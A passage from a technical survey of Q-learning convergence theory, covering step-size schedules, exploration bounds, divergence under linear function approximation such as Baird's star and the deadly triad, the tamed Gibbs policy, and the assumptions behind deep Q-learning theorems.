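In the roulette game, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid where each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10 and reaching the goal gave +5. Double Q-learning collected far more reward there, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the correct value of 0.36. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that double Q-learning needs fewer samples than Q-learning.

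### Step sizes that fall to zero at a set time

Constant step sizes forget the starting values quickly but leave a permanent error, while shrinking ones remove that error but forget slowly. One compromise is to fix the length of the run in advance and let the step size fall in a straight line to zero:

αₜ = η × (1 − t/n)

Here η is the initial step size and n is now the total number of steps. The schedule is already common in training large language models. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) gives the first theory of it for Q-learning, in the setting with a simulator. The bound on the final error has two parts, apart from constants:

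e^(−cn) × (starting error) + 1/n^(1/4)

The starting error disappears exponentially fast. Step sizes of 1/t^0.8 only reduce it like e^(−ct^0.2), where c is some positive constant.

For γ = 0.9, the theorem limits η to about 0.12. In the one-state example, a run with η = 0.1 brings the entry from 1 to 0.1 in about 460 steps, compared with about 5,000 for the schedule 1/n^0.8. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the same drop takes about 46,000 steps, compared with 230 million for that schedule.

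The second part of the bound, which comes from noise, is less favourable. Reducing 1/n^(1/4) tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. For step sizes of 1/t^0.8, the matching term is 1/t^0.4, and the same reduction takes only about 316 times as many. The linear schedule therefore has the advantage while the starting error dominates, but the older schedule can have the better bound in a very long run.

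The 2026 paper also analyses steeper versions, αₜ = η(1 − t/n)^ν, for which the noise term scales as 1/n^(ν/(2(ν+1))). Larger values of ν bring this closer to 1/√n but increase the constant in front. The best ν grows like log₂ log n. It rises only from about 3.8 to 4.8 as the run length goes from a million steps to a trillion, so fixing ν in advance loses little.

The classical theorem does not apply to any of these schedules, because the step sizes in a run of fixed length add up to a finite number. The table stops changing at the end of the run whether or not its values are correct. Convergence here means that longer runs, each with its own schedule, end closer to Q*. Continuing past step n requires a new schedule.

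### One trajectory instead of a simulator

An agent that moves through the world can't ask for one outcome of every state-action pair. It updates only the pair it has just visited, and some pairs come up rarely. Li and colleagues extend their result to this case, assuming that the behaviour policy is fixed and that the agent's starting point stops mattering in the long run. The number of steps needed is then about

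1/(μ(1−γ)⁴ε²) + M/(μ(1−γ))

where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest pair and M is the mixing time. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's whereabouts no longer depend on where it started.

If the agent visits 1,000 pairs equally often, μ is 0.001. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 10⁹, as it was with a simulator. If the rarest pair gets one step in a million, the first term rises to 10¹², even if the agent visits all the others often. The original theorem only requires the visits to each pair to continue forever, but a finite-time bound also depends on how frequent they are.

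The second term does not depend on the accuracy required, so it acts as a fixed start-up period. With a mixing time of 10,000 steps and μ = 0.001, it is 10⁸, a tenth of the first term. It dominates when the agent very rarely moves between different parts of the world, because a long stretch of experience then contains little information about the other parts.

Li and colleagues show that, with a constant step size and a long enough run, the first term cannot be much smaller. Choosing the step size in their theorem requires knowing μ and the length of the run in advance, but μ is usually unknown in an unfamiliar environment.

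Better proofs have greatly lowered these bounds for the same algorithm. An earlier bound by Qu and Wierman was of order M/(μ²(1−γ)⁵ε²). For the example with μ = 0.001 and M = 10,000, it gives 10¹⁷ steps, while the newer bound gives about 10⁹. A large upper bound is therefore weak evidence that an agent will learn slowly.

### When the behaviour policy changes

Most finite-time bounds assume a fixed behaviour policy, but in practice the agent usually changes its behaviour as it learns. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, give the first finite-time bound for this case under the sole assumption that some policy can reach every state from every other. Earlier analyses had assumed that every policy the agent might use visits all states reasonably often.

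Their agent picks a random action with a fixed probability, for example 0.1. Otherwise it uses a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher entries a higher probability but never rules any action out. The number of steps needed for an error of ε still grows like 1/ε², as with a fixed policy. The dependence on exploration is much worse. Let λ be the probability of random action divided by the number of actions, and let r be a number of steps within which a suitable policy has a reasonable chance of getting from any state to any other. The bound contains the factor

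1/λ^(4r+2)

If there are two actions and the agent acts at random one time in ten, λ is 0.05. The factor is then 64 million for r = 1 and about 4 × 10²⁸ for r = 5. Halving how often the agent acts at random multiplies the bound for r = 5 by about 4 million.

Taking fewer random actions makes the Q-table converge more slowly, but the agent behaves better while it learns, and its behaviour ends up closer to the optimal policy. The bound on convergence time may well be far too pessimistic, but Nanda and Chen's simulations confirm that learning is slower than with a fixed exploratory policy.

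Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of the ordinary epsilon-greedy agent. Their own proof does not cover it because its action probabilities can jump.

### The combination lock

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable if the agent explores at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a known example called the combination lock, with episodes of H steps. During the first half of an episode, one action keeps the agent in a special state, and any other action sends it to states where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. If it is still in the special state after H/2 steps, it can earn 1 on each remaining step.

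Suppose all entries start at 0 and the agent breaks ties at random. Until it first enters the whole combination correctly, every reward and target is 0, so no entry changes. With two actions and 40 steps per episode, the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. With 80 steps per episode, it happens about once in a trillion.

Someone watching the run would see an unchanging table and a flat reward curve, although learning has not yet begun. An epsilon-greedy agent eventually tries every sequence of actions, so it will find the combination and the convergence theorem holds, but searching for a long sequence with random actions is very slow.

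Jin and colleagues replace random exploration with optimism. Every entry starts at H, the highest total reward an episode can give, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. Each target also includes a bonus, which is proportional to

√(H³/t)

on the tth visit to a pair at a given step of the episode, apart from a logarithmic factor. After four times as many visits, the bonus is half as large.

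In the combination lock, an agent that takes a wrong action gets no reward, and the entries along that path fall with repeated visits. The entries for untried actions are still high, so the agent tries those next. It no longer has to guess the whole combination at once.

The proof first shows that the bonuses are large enough to offset unlucky samples, so with high probability no entry ever falls below its correct value. If the agent chooses a poor action, the entry for that action must therefore be too high. Each further visit reduces the excess, so it can be large only for state-action pairs with few visits, which limits the number of serious mistakes.

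The step size matters here too. Jin and colleagues use (H + 1)/(H + t), which nearly matches the third schedule in the one-state example, with H in place of the effective horizon. This schedule puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the visits. Errors can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H from one step of the episode to the next, and by a factor of less than e (about 2.72) over H steps. With step sizes of 1/t, the early estimates would keep too much weight, and the known guarantees are exponential in H.

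The resulting bound is on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. For S states, A actions and T steps in all, the regret is at most of order

√(H⁴SAT)

A bonus that accounts for the observed variation in the next states' values reduces H⁴ to H³ for long runs. No method can do better than √(H²SAT) in general. Since regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to 0.

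With the refined bonus, the agent finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about H⁴SA/ε² steps. Doubling the episode length from 40 to 80 steps multiplies this bound by 16. In the combination lock, the same doubling makes random exploration about a million times slower.

Optimism and overestimation both produce entries that are too high, but the optimism bonus shrinks as the agent tries an action more. Van Hasselt points out that Q-learning still overvalued the roulette bets after trying each one many thousands of times. The regret bound also does not guarantee that the whole table is accurate, because once an action's entry has fallen below that of a better one, the optimistic agent has little reason to try it again and may never learn its exact value.

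Jin and colleagues' agent starts afresh after every H steps, so a single mistake can cost at most H. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, adapted the method to discounted problems without restarts. They count the steps at which the agent's current policy is more than ε worse than optimal, and prove that there are at most about

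SA / ((1−γ)⁷ε²)

of them. The best earlier result, for a variant called delayed Q-learning, was SA/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴). For 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 10¹² and 10¹⁵ steps.

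## Replacing the table with a linear approximation

The number of samples that tabular Q-learning needs grows with the number of state-action pairs, because each visit updates the table's entry for only one pair. A robot arm with six joints, each measured to one of 100 positions, has 100⁶ states, or a trillion. An agent that visited a thousand new states every second would need about 32 years to visit them all.

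A linear approximation replaces the table with a short list of weights. The designer describes each state-action pair by a few numbers called features, such as the height of the gripper or its distance from the target. The agent then computes

Q(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + … + w_d x_d(s, a)

where the x's are the features and the w's are the weights. Only the weights change during learning. After each step, linear Q-learning updates every weight as follows:

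new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) × xᵢ(s, a)

The term in brackets is the difference between the usual target and the current value, and each feature sets how much of the correction its weight receives. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With other features, one update usually changes the values of many pairs. This lets the agent generalise, but the convergence proofs relied on each update changing only one entry.

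### Fitting can undo the contraction

An example that Sutton and Barto use in their textbook needs only one weight. There are two states with one action each, and their values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are 0, so w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose the agent updates only the first state, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1:

new w = w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

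The weight grows by 8 per cent per update, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but also moves the target away by a larger amount. The weight still grows without bound when the step sizes shrink as 1/n, which meets the Robbins–Monro conditions. It then grows roughly like n^0.8 and reaches about 68,000 after a million updates.

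The Bellman operator is still a contraction in this example. If w = 1, the values are 1 and 2, so the largest error is 2. The operator turns these values into 1.8 and 0, which reduces the largest error to 1.8. But no weight produces the values 1.8 and 0. A fit that considers only the first state picks w = 1.8, which gives the second state a value of 3.6 and doubles the largest error from 1.8 to 3.6.

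More generally, one can apply the Bellman operator to the current values and then choose the weights that minimize the average squared error in fitting the result, counting each state-action pair in proportion to how often it occurs. Values that stay the same after both steps solve the projected Bellman equation. Lee and Lim (2026) note in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this equation may have no solution or more than one, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation always has exactly one.

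Linear Q-learning takes small steps instead of refitting all the weights each time, and Lee and Lim show that the two procedures can behave differently. In one of their examples, two states have features of 1 and −10, and 99 per cent of the updates concern the first state. Repeated fitting multiplies the weight by about −4 in each round, while the average Q-learning update with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct weight at once. In another, a single state has a feature of 10 and a reward of 0. Repeated fitting multiplies the weight by 0.9 and converges, but Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by

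1 − 0.5 × 10² × (1 − 0.9) = −4

This second failure is easy to fix because any step size below 0.2 makes the weight shrink, whereas no positive step size makes it shrink in the example with w and 2w.

### Baird's star and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird published a counterexample in 1995 in which the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, rather than updating only one of two states. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) describes it in detail. There are six outer states, one central state and two actions. One action always leads to the centre, and the other leads to a random outer state. All rewards are 0. The behaviour policy chooses the inward action with probability 1/7, so the agent spends an equal share of its time in each of the seven states.

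The value of moving inward from outer state i is 2wᵢ + w₁₄, and the value of staying in the centre is w₇ + 2w₁₄. In each state, the value of the outward action is a single weight. Baird showed that the weights diverge if the discount factor is high enough.

The shared weight w₁₄ causes the trouble. Suppose w₇ is 10, all other weights are 1, γ is 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. Moving inward then has a value of 3 in an outer state and 12 in the centre. One update of an outer state towards its target of 11.88 increases w₁₄ by 0.888, which raises the centre's value by about 1.78. One update of the centre lowers that value by only 0.06. On average, six of every seven inward moves start in an outer state and one starts in the centre.

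In Meyn's version, Q-learning diverges because each small step also changes values other than the one it is meant to correct. The number of weights is not the cause. There are 14 weights for 14 state-action pairs, and they can reproduce any table exactly, so repeated exact fitting would converge to Q*, as in the tabular case.

Sutton and Barto call the combination behind these failures the deadly triad: function approximation, learning from one's own estimates, and off-policy data. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in the example with w and 2w:

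- With a separate entry for each state, the first entry settles at 0.9 times the second, which never changes.
- If the target is the reward the agent actually goes on to collect, which is 0, each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- If the agent follows each episode to its end and updates both states, the second update multiplies w by 0.6, so an episode multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648.

The maximum in the update rule has no effect here because each state has only one action. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) also treats divergence as a problem even for methods that only evaluate a fixed policy. Sound linear methods exist for that task, but choosing the best action as well is harder because the greedy policy changes with the weights.

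### Weights that never settle

The weights can diverge, stay bounded without converging, converge to values that produce a poor policy, or converge to values that produce a good one.

Sometimes the weights cannot converge because there is no value for them to converge to. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with one weight, w, two actions and a behaviour policy that picks actions by tossing a coin. The features are positive, so the sign of w decides which action looks better. The average change in w, plotted against w, therefore follows one straight line when w is positive and another when it is negative.

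For example, suppose the average change in the weight w is proportional to 1 − 0.5w when w is positive and 1 + 0.8w when w is negative. The projected Bellman equation then has two solutions, 2 and −1.25. A weight that starts above −1.25 tends to 2, but one that starts below it diverges to minus infinity. If different costs change the 1 to −1, the average change is negative everywhere, so the equation has no solution and the weight decreases without bound from any starting point.

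A changing behaviour policy can produce endless oscillation instead. The epsilon-greedy agent in the two identical-looking rooms is a simple example, because sharing one row between two states is a form of linear approximation. Geoffrey Gordon described this "chattering" in Sarsa in 1996. In 2000 he proved that the weights in Sarsa with linear approximation stay within a bounded region, though they may oscillate there forever.

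*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) attributes the behavior in Gordon's example to jumps in the policy when one action's value overtakes another's. It proves that linear Sarsa converges with probability 1 in a finite MDP if the policy always explores and changes smoothly enough with the weights. But the theorem gives no practical figure for how smooth the policy must be. It also stops applying if exploration fades to zero, because the policy then approaches the greedy one, which has these jumps.

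### Conditions that guarantee convergence

For Q-learning itself, Melo and colleagues assume a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, the Robbins–Monro conditions, and features none of which is redundant. They add a condition on how well the behaviour policy covers the greedy actions. Take any weights, square the values they give, and average these squares over the actions the behaviour policy takes. The result must exceed

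2γ² × (the same average over greedy actions)

by a fixed margin, whichever weights define the greedy actions. The weights then converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation.

The 2008 version of this condition omitted the factor 2, and Melo and colleagues corrected it in November 2026. Their proof shows that two solutions of the differential equation for the average update approach each other. The two solutions can have different greedy actions, and allowing for both sets of actions produces the factor 2.

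The corrected condition is very restrictive. If the features are equally large for all actions, it can only hold for γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Even an ordinary table can fail it, although Q-learning with a table converges for every γ below 1. With two actions chosen by coin toss, the behaviour policy takes the greedy action half the time, so the condition requires 2γ² to be less than 1/2, which means γ must be below 0.5. Melo and colleagues emphasise that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and write that this one will seldom hold in practice.

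Lee and Lim propose a less demanding test. At each average update, the difference between two sets of weights changes as if multiplied by a matrix that depends on which actions are greedy. The test uses the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest rate at which a product of these matrices can grow over all possible sequences. If it is below 1, the average updates converge exponentially fast to a unique solution. In the example with w and 2w, the only matrix is the number 1.08, so the test correctly does not guarantee convergence.

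The test is conservative because it allows for sequences of greedy policies that never occur in a real run. It also requires knowing the transition probabilities, and the number of deterministic policies grows quickly, exceeding a million with just 20 states and two actions. For updates from random samples, Lee and Lim assume that the samples are independent, which is not true for an agent moving through the world.

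Convergence does not guarantee a good policy either. Melo and colleagues note that the limit may not be useful if the features can represent Q* only poorly. Mehta and Meyn identify the table and the linear MDP as two settings in which the average update is known to lead to a stable limit. In a linear MDP, the next state comes from a mixture of a few unknown distributions, and the features are the known mixing proportions. Dividing the states into small cells, as with the robot's position, can also give a good limit.

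### A policy that keeps the weights bounded

*The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (Meyn, 2024) proves that the original linear Q-learning update keeps the weights bounded if the agent explores in a particular way. For almost three decades before that, researchers widely believed that linear Q-learning could diverge without modification or strong assumptions.

With probability ε the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it chooses action a with a probability proportional to

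exp(κ × Q(s, a)), where κ = κ₀/‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and κ₀ is a large constant. When the length is below 1, κ stays on the order of κ₀. Suppose κ₀ is 20, the weight vector has length 100, and two actions have values of 60 and 50. Then κ is 0.2, and the better action is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. If all the weights double, the values become 120 and 100, but κ falls to 0.1 and the probabilities stay the same. Meyn calls this the tamed Gibbs policy.

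The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The MDP is finite, and an agent that acts purely at random settles into one set of states without a fixed cycle.
- Under random actions, no feature is redundant.
- The step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.
- κ₀ is large enough, and ε is less than (1−γ)²/((1−γ)² + γ²).

Under these assumptions, the length of the weight vector eventually stays below a fixed bound with probability 1, and the bound is the same for all starting weights. The projected Bellman equation also has at least one solution.

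The reason is easiest to see for an agent that evaluates the policy it follows. Let Q be the value of the current pair and Q′ the value of the next one. Leaving rewards aside, the average update changes the squared length of the weight vector in proportion to

γ × average(Q × Q′) − average(Q²)

In the long run, each pair appears as the next pair as often as it appears as the current pair, so Q and Q′ have the same average square. The average of Q × Q′ can't exceed that average square, so the whole expression is at most −(1−γ) × average(Q²). The weights therefore shrink. Rewards can push the other way, but their effect grows only in proportion to the length of the weight vector, while the shrinking effect grows with the square of that length and is therefore larger once the vector is long enough.

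In the example with w and 2w, the agent updates the first state but never the second, so the current and next values do not match. The expression is 0.9 × 2w² − w² = 0.8w², which is positive, so the weight grows.

Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state rather than the value of the action the agent will take. If the agent is nearly greedy, the two are almost the same, and the limit on ε keeps the remaining difference small enough. The limit is strict, at about 1.2 per cent for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 per cent for γ = 0.99.

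Meyn's experiments suggest that the true limit is often much higher. Meyn ran Q-learning on Baird's star with a reward of 10 in the centre and an ordinary epsilon-greedy policy. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged for γ = 0.95 but diverged for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, they were stable for ε between 0.05 and 0.2. After 10 million steps with ε = 0.05, the averaged weights gave staying in the centre a value of about 1,004, against a correct value of 1,000. Some outward actions, which the agent rarely took, still had estimated values far below the correct 980. The boundedness theorem does not cover epsilon-greedy exploration, because that policy changes discontinuously with the weights, but Meyn proves that the projected Bellman equation has a solution in that case too.

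### How fast the weights approach the bounded set

Meyn's theorem does not limit how long the weights take to come within the bound. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, supplies a rate for the same kind of policy. Again ε must be small enough and κ₀ large enough, and an agent acting at random must be able to reach every state from every other without a fixed cycle. With step sizes of α/(t + t₀), where t₀ is large enough, they prove that after some time

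average of ‖w‖² ≤ C₁ × ‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^(C₂α) + C₃

Here w₀ is the starting weight vector, and the average is over all possible runs. The first term is the influence of the starting weights, which shrinks toward 0. It shrinks faster than any negative power of t if the step sizes shrink more slowly than 1/t. The second term, C₃, is a constant that depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the sizes of the rewards and features. When Liu and colleagues apply the same method to a table, they obtain a bound on the distance from Q* that does tend to 0.

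Neither theorem contradicts the counterexamples, because the agents behave differently. Baird's agent follows a fixed policy, whereas the theorems require a nearly greedy policy that changes with the weights. In Meyn's diverging run, ε was about 5,000 times the theorem's limit. The example with w and 2w has only one action, so the choice of exploration policy has no effect. But an agent that moved through the states would also update the second one, and the weight would shrink.

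*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the benefit of the new policy differently. It attributes the instability to a feedback loop in which large weights make the policy too greedy, and the greedy policy exploits errors that make the weights larger still. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Meyn's results, in which greedier behaviour stabilised Baird's star and the proof needs κ₀ to be large. Meyn's proof divides by ‖w‖ so that the average update changes smoothly even when the weights are very large, as the theory of stochastic approximation requires.

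### Bounded, but not necessarily right

Proving that the weights stay bounded does not establish where they end up. With a single weight, Mehta and Meyn prove that linear Q-learning under the tamed Gibbs policy converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, existing theory does not rule out an endless cycle, and with more than two the behaviour could be even more complicated.

They also show that the agent can converge to the wrong solution even when the features can represent Q* exactly. Their example has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.75, and the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The first of the two features is Q* itself, so weights of (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the optimal table for a different, invented set of costs. When the agent explores with ε = 0.001 and κ₀ = 20, there are two stable solutions, one close to (1, 0) and the other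 close to (0, 1).

The optimal policy always takes action 1. Under the invented costs, action 1 in state 0 costs 4.49 instead of 1.03, so the second table favours action 0 there, which costs 3.33. The real and invented costs are the same for the two actions this second policy takes, so an agent following it sees evidence against the wrong table only when it occasionally tries action 1 in state 0. Those rare visits would eventually correct the entry in a table, but with shared weights, the far more frequent updates from the other state-action pairs outweigh them.

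From state 0, the policy at the wrong solution has an expected discounted cost of 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each. They started every run from the same weights, chosen so that about half the runs would approach each solution. They recommend making several runs, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best.

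Purely random actions work better in this example. The correct weights are then the only solution, and the average update leads to them from any starting point. A nearly greedy policy creates a false solution here, but it prevents the weights from diverging in Baird's star, where they can diverge under a random policy. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why random actions succeed in their example.

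Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) studied the epsilon-greedy version, in which the average update jumps whenever the greedy policy changes. They used differential inclusions, a generalisation of differential equations that allows such jumps, to explain why linear Q-learning and Sarsa can oscillate, have several possible limits, or even converge to the worst policy. Liu and colleagues note that this analysis assumes each sample is drawn anew from the long-run distribution of the current policy, rather than from one continuous path.

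Some of these difficulties would remain even with a better proof. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is linear in the given features. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently solve every such problem.

### Changing the algorithm

Other researchers have modified Q-learning to obtain stronger guarantees. The example with w and 2w shows what each modification does.

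A target network is a second copy of the weights, which the agent uses to compute targets and refreshes only occasionally. If the copied weight is v, the target for the first state is 1.8v, and w converges to 1.8v before the next refresh. The weight therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh, and by a factor of more than 2,000 after 13 refreshes. A target network alone slows the divergence but does not prevent it.

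Truncation limits the values used in the targets. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between -1 and 1, no correct value can exceed 10 when γ = 0.9, so the program can clip the second state's value at 10. The target for the first state is then at most 9, and a weight that starts at 1 grows until it settles at 9. The weight no longer diverges, but the agent values the two states at 9 and 18 instead of the correct 0.

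Projection moves the weights back whenever they leave a chosen region. If the limit is 100, the weight climbs to 100 and stays there. Projection itself keeps the weights bounded, so bounded weights alone are not evidence that the agent has learned anything.

Regularisation pulls every weight towards zero. If each update also subtracts α × w, the example becomes

new w = w + 0.1 × (0.8w − w) = 0.98w

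and the weight converges to the correct value, 0. But the same pull distorts other answers. In a world with one state, one action, a reward of 1 and a feature of 1, the correct value is 10, and the regularised agent converges to 1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.91.

Zap Q-learning estimates the matrix of derivatives of the average update with respect to the weights, then multiplies each update by the negative inverse of that matrix, as Newton's method does. In the example, the matrix is the single number 0.8, so the average update becomes −w and the weight converges to 0.

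Baird's remedy was to minimise the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Here that is (1.8w − w)² = 0.64w², which is smallest at w = 0. *Analysis of Control Bellman Residual Minimization for Markov Decision Problem* (2026) notes that such methods can find a meaningful solution even when approximation destroys the contraction, but are often less efficient in practice. According to Meyn, the slowest part of the learning has a rate of order (1−γ)² instead of 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, that is about a hundred times slower.

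| Modification | What the proofs establish | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Target network with truncation | No divergence, but convergence only for a table | The limit can be wrong, and a solution of the original equation may not exist |
| Projection | Bounded weights | Someone has to choose the region, and the weights can get stuck at its edge |
| Regularisation | A unique solution, if the pull is strong enough | It is the solution of a different equation |
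| Zap Q-learning | Convergence, under conditions on the matrix that nobody has verified for linear Q-learning | A matrix inversion at every step in the standard version |
| Minimising the Bellman error | Bounded weights under the tamed Gibbs policy, and convergence under strong assumptions | Slower learning, possibly several minima, and a need to average over next states |

Meyn points out that if the step sizes shrink to zero and the weights converge, the limit must solve the projected Bellman equation, with or without a target network. If that equation has no solution, adding a target network therefore cannot make the weights converge with such step sizes. Mehta and Meyn also found two minima of the Bellman error in their two-state example, so a method that reliably reaches a minimum can still end at the wrong one.

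Another approach is to choose an approximation that keeps the contraction. In the example with w and 2w, the second state's value is always twice the first's, so the approximation extrapolates beyond what the agent has observed, which an average cannot do. If every value is a weighted average of observed targets, with positive weights that add up to 1, then changing the targets by at most d changes every value by at most d. The fit therefore never increases the largest error, and the Bellman operator multiplies that error by at most γ.

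*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (Wang, 2026) uses this property for problems with continuous states. The agent stores every state-action pair it has visited and estimates a value by averaging over them, giving nearby pairs the most weight. Wang assumes bounded rewards, continuous dynamics and a fixed behaviour policy whose long-run distribution does not depend on the starting point. The estimates then converge with probability 1, uniformly over all pairs, to the solution of a smoothed Bellman equation.

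The memory and the work per step both grow with the number of steps. After a million steps, the agent has stored a million visited pairs and performed on the order of a trillion operations. Averaging over a narrower neighbourhood can bring the limit as close to Q* as the designer likes. But each observation then updates the estimates for fewer other pairs, so the agent needs more observations, as it did with a table.

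## Deep Q-learning: theorems and measured behaviour

Deep Q-learning replaces the hand-chosen features of linear Q-learning with features that a neural network learns. The network passes the state through several layers, and the last one gives a value for each action. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the features keep changing while the agent learns.

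### The deep Q-network

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari 2600 video games from screen images. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Fan, Wang and colleagues single out two additions to Q-learning as crucial to DQN's success.

One technique used in deep Q-learning is a replay buffer, which holds the latest million transitions. The network trains on small random batches from this buffer instead of learning from each step as it happens. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, whereas a random batch mixes experience from many moments.

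The other is a target network, the frozen copy of the weights that also appears in linear Q-learning. Training reduces the average over a batch of

(r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where Q_old comes from the frozen copy. The targets stay fixed between refreshes, so the network faces an ordinary curve-fitting problem. If it solved that problem perfectly, Q would become BQ_old, and each refresh would apply the Bellman operator once.

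van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, used a typical set-up. Their agents trained on 32 stored transitions after every four steps, so each transition served about eight times on average. Where there was a target network, it was 2,500 steps between refreshes. Rewards beyond −1 or 1 counted as −1 or 1, and γ was 0.99.

The rewards are therefore bounded and the discount factor is below 1, as the tabular theorem requires. A target network would also do no harm with a table, because Tsitsiklis's proof allows updates from old copies that eventually go out of use. But DQN drops most of the other conditions:

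- The values share weights, so each update changes many of them.
- The agent never sees most of the possible screens, and sees many others only once.
- The step size does not shrink as the Robbins–Monro conditions require.
- The buffer supplies old outcomes repeatedly instead of a fresh one for each update.
- A few recent frames may not contain everything that affects what happens next.

### What the neural-network theorems assume

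Fan and colleagues analyse an idealised DQN known as fitted Q-iteration. They replace the replay buffer with n fresh, independent samples for each of K refits, and they assume that every refit finds the best possible weights. In a simple case, the average loss from following the final greedy policy instead of the optimal one is at most

C × n^(−β/(2β+t)) + 4γ^(K+1)R/(1−γ)²

Here R is the largest reward, β measures how smooth the function to be learned is, and t is the number of inputs it depends on. C contains the number of actions, the effective horizon and some logarithms.

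With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the second term is 40,000 × 0.99^(K+1). No policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is uninformative for the first 527 refits. The term falls below 1 after about 1,054 refits. A run by van Hasselt and colleagues was long enough for about 2,000 refreshes of the target network. But it made only 625 small weight updates between refreshes, which is far from a perfect fit.

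The first term shrinks more slowly with added samples when t is larger. For β = 1, which roughly means that the function has a limited slope, reducing the term tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples if t is 2 and a trillion times as many if t is 10.

The theorem also requires completeness, which means that when the Bellman operator is applied to any of the networks, another network in the class can closely approximate the result. The example with w and 2w lacks this property, because no weight produces the values 1.8 and 0. The essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls completeness an extremely strong assumption and argues that it puts theory at odds with practice. Fan and colleagues had already argued that it holds when the rewards and transitions are smooth enough.

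The other main assumption is coverage, meaning that the samples include, often enough, every kind of situation that any sequence of policies could lead to. If only a good player can reach a game's later levels, collecting such samples requires having already solved the exploration problem.

Two other theorems cover small updates to the weights instead of assuming perfect refits. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats Q-learning with a two-layer network. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) allows any number of layers and data from a single trajectory.

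Both proofs rely on very wide networks. When a layer has a huge number of units, tiny changes to all its weights add up to a large change in the output, so no weight has to move far from its random starting value. Over such short distances the output is almost linear in the weights, so training the network is like linear Q-learning with a very large set of random features.

Both algorithms also use projection to keep the weights near their starting values. For layers of width m, Xu and Gu allow each layer to move a distance of order 1/√m, while the weights of a hidden layer have a length of about √m. Training can therefore change such a layer by only about one part in m. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average squared error over T steps is at most

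(error of the best available approximation) + 1/√T + 1/m^(1/6)

The last term is 0.35 for a width of 512, and reducing it to 0.1 takes a width of a million.

Because these networks are nearly linear, the theorems require a condition like the one Melo and colleagues imposed on how often the behaviour policy takes greedy actions. If the network can change one action's value without affecting the others, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability meets the condition only for γ below 0.71. With ten equally likely actions, the limit is 0.32. Cai and colleagues conceded that the condition is strong, but knew of no weaker one even for the linear case.

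*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) raises a further objection to Xu and Gu's result. For a network of fixed width, part of the bound grows slowly with the number of steps T, so the bound cannot guarantee arbitrary accuracy, however large T is. Fixing T first and then making the network wide enough avoids this, but a longer run then needs a wider network.

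| | Fan and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Xu and Gu | Agents of van Hasselt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh independent samples for each refit | Independent samples under a fixed policy | One trajectory of a fixed policy | Stored experience of a changing epsilon-greedy policy |
| Training | Perfect refits | Small updates with projection | Small updates with projection | About 1.2 million small updates |
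| Network | Mostly zero weights, size grows with n | Two layers, very wide | Any depth, very wide | Four layers, at most 512 units in the hidden layer |

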